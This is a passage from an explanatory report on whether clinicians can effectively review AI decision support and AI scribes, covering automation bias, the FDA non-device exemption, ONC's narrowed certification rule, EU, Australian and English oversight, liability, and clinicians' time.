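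Modi (2026) writes in *When AI Becomes Extra Work*, an essay with no new data, that health systems using AI decision support monitor override rates and compliance dashboards. In some organisations, clinicians feel they must explain themselves more when they ignore the AI than when they follow it. Monitoring can add to this pressure. If overriding the AI takes two minutes of typing and agreeing takes one click, a tired clinician has a reason to agree without reading.

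A hospital could reduce that pressure by occasionally asking clinicians for a reason when they accept advice, too. Nobody seems to have tested this, and clinicians might answer with a stock phrase, as they do for alerts. Penda Health's combination of coaching and feedback on unresolved red alerts looks more promising, though technical repairs may explain part of the improvement.

### The FDA's test of independent review

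US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device on the assumption that a clinician will review its advice. The FDA calls this software "non-device" decision support, according to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley. The last of several conditions for the exemption is that the developer must intend the software to let a health professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations" (statutory wording quoted in the FDA guidance), so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

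To meet this test, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify the intended use, the patients it is for and the data it needs. The developer should also describe in plain language how it built and validated the algorithm, according to the law firm Frier Levitt. Developers have long found this condition difficult to meet. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) says the 2022 version of the guidance seemed to require disclosures that were "virtually impossible" to make and left developers unsure how much they could keep secret.

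The 2026 version adds that the FDA will consider how urgent the clinician's decision is and how automated the software is. The National Law Review notes that software for urgent decisions is therefore still more likely to count as a medical device. That makes sense, because a doctor treating suspected sepsis has little time to read how a model was validated.

But the test depends on what the developer intends the software to let doctors do, so a developer can pass it by supplying a clear explanation that no doctor ever opens. The FDA's recommended disclosures also describe the algorithm in general, so they would do little to help a doctor recognize that a recommendation is wrong for a particular patient.

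The exemption also doesn't determine how every tool is regulated. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) says that risk scores in emergency departments are often unregulated tools that hospitals built themselves. Raj Ratwani, a researcher at the US hospital system MedStar Health who studies how people use technology, told KFF Health News that no federal safeguard exists for vetting AI scribes.

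### The US rule on model cards and usability tests

Another US agency, ONC, has recently dropped a requirement to give clinicians information about AI. ONC sets the certification standards for health record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals and doctors need certified software to avoid cuts in their Medicare payments. In December 2025, ONC proposed removing 34 of the 60 standards. The final version, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), appeared on October 28, and most of it takes effect on December 28 or January 1.

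The final rule is much narrower than the proposal. It removes 14 standards, revises seven and leaves 39 unchanged. But the changes that matter most for review went through:

- Developers no longer have to supply "model cards", which describe how an AI tool was designed, tested and meant to be used.
- They no longer have to meet the rule's risk-management requirements for predictive tools.
- They no longer have to test finished designs on users and report the results. They only have to attest that they meet the design standard.

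ONC kept a requirement to collect feedback on "evidence-based" decision support, which includes rule-based alerts, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*.

ONC's reasoning for removing model cards relies on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information. This is plausible, because a doctor with a patient waiting has little use for an account of a model's training data. But the cards could also help the people who choose a hospital's software and set its thresholds, so low use at the bedside is a weak reason to remove them. HealthDay reports that the American Hospital Association argued the information was critical for trust and patient safety, and that the American College of Physicians gave a similar warning.

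Hospitals and clinicians also objected that they would now have to vet AI tools themselves, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) suggests that they can still ask for the same information in their contracts. But a large hospital group is better placed to insist on it than a small clinic. ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule.

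The end of mandatory usability testing could matter more to individual clinicians. Ratwani gives the example of a doctor ordering Tylenol who has to choose from 30 versions at different doses. Testing the screen on doctors would expose that problem before a patient got the wrong dose. Supporters reply that the old rules burdened developers and slowed innovation. Ryan Howells, a consultant whose firm backed the proposal, called federal regulations "the single biggest inhibitor to true clinical innovation". Developers may keep testing voluntarily, but hospitals will no longer be able to count on seeing the results.

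### Human oversight in Europe, Australia and England

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design each system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

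An EU amending law, in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as emergency patient triage, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, including many medical devices. An AI scribe that is neither a medical device nor on the list would usually fall outside Article 14.

Knowing about automation bias may not protect anyone from it. Wrong advice still misled the physicians in Pakistan after their 20-hour course. Article 14's requirement that people be able to override a system has the same weakness as the FDA's test, because a doctor who can override bad advice may never notice that it is bad.

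In its 2025 guidance on AI scribes, the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care warned that clinicians are prone to automation bias when they assume a scribe's output is accurate and complete. It also said that responsibility for the quality and accuracy of AI-written records "remains with the clinician", as quoted by Bala.

England's health service uses 27 different scribes. Stanciuc reports that the medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, had not classified scribes as medical devices by the end of August 2026, so they did not have to pass its safety and effectiveness tests before clinics adopted them. The regulator published guidance that month, but England still had no national oversight of the tools. In practice, the main check is therefore the clinician who signs the note, followed by the patient.

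### Who is responsible for a signed error

Under guidance like Australia's, a clinician who signs a draft takes responsibility for its errors. That doesn't settle how a court would divide the blame if the vendor had sold a faulty product or the hospital had given clinicians no time to read the drafts.

Clinicians can get into trouble whether they follow an AI tool's advice or override it. Toro-Tobon describes a doctor who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and sees what looks like a harmless cyst, but an AI tool rates it highly suspicious for cancer. If the doctor follows the tool, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. A doctor who overrides it has to document the reasons and reassure the patient, and may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the tool turns out to be right.

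There is hardly any evidence that liability makes clinicians check more carefully, as it is supposed to. None of the studies discussed so far compared clinicians who faced different legal risks. Modi suggests that clinicians who fear blame may rely more on the AI, because following it feels safer than defending their own judgement. Liability would then change their behaviour without making them check more. Fear of being sued may also make other doctors, even in the same hospital, read every word.

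Indirect evidence is not encouraging. Staff at Mayo Clinic routinely overrode some alerts that were there to meet regulatory requirements, though those requirements applied more to the hospital than to individual doctors. The Kenyan clinicians did respond when managers showed them their own results, which suggests that prompt feedback from a supervisor may work better than a small chance of a lawsuit years later. A fair test would randomly assign clinicians to different audit or feedback policies and measure how many planted errors they catch.

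### Whether clinicians have time to check

The main objection to all these rules is that clinicians don't have time to follow them, so patients would depend on a check that may not happen. Toro-Tobon argues that clinicians already work at the limits of their time and attention, and that relying on them to catch errors from complex AI systems shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

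Reviewing AI output involves more than reading drafts, and the work adds up. Modi adds that a clinician who gets a high-risk score often has to check the underlying data, acknowledge the alert and record whether they agree, even when the patient's condition is already obvious. AHRQ points out that people remember information better when they have produced it themselves. Doctors who use scribes may therefore recall less about their patients than if they had written the notes, which would leave them with less to check the draft against.

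Defenders of review reply that the errors are real and someone has to catch them. Even an unreliable check can be well worth having, particularly when the alternative is no check. If the serious-error rate at UC Davis applied to all 7,545 notes in the pilot, about 400 drafts contained a serious error. Physicians who caught only half of those errors would still have kept about 200 out of patients' records.

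The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Toro-Tobon argues that review can't be relied on as a failsafe, which is compatible with keeping it. It is harder to decide where review is worth the time. A doctor checking a visit note was in the room and may know that the patient never mentioned diabetes, which makes the doctor a better check than almost any software. A doctor rechecking a diagnosis from the same written case that the AI read has no such advantage, and may replace a right answer with a wrong one. Rules that require the same review of both will waste some of clinicians' time.

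Managers also decide how much time clinicians have to check notes. According to HealthDay, a study of five hospitals found that the doctors who made the most use of AI scribes saved more than half an hour a day. Paul Boyer, a Kaiser Permanente psychotherapist who spends time correcting his scribe's notes, worries that managers will fill the expected savings with more patients. Kaiser says it doesn't require clinicians to use AI. If a clinic books another patient into that half hour, it has to find time for checking elsewhere or accept that clinicians will sign some notes unread.
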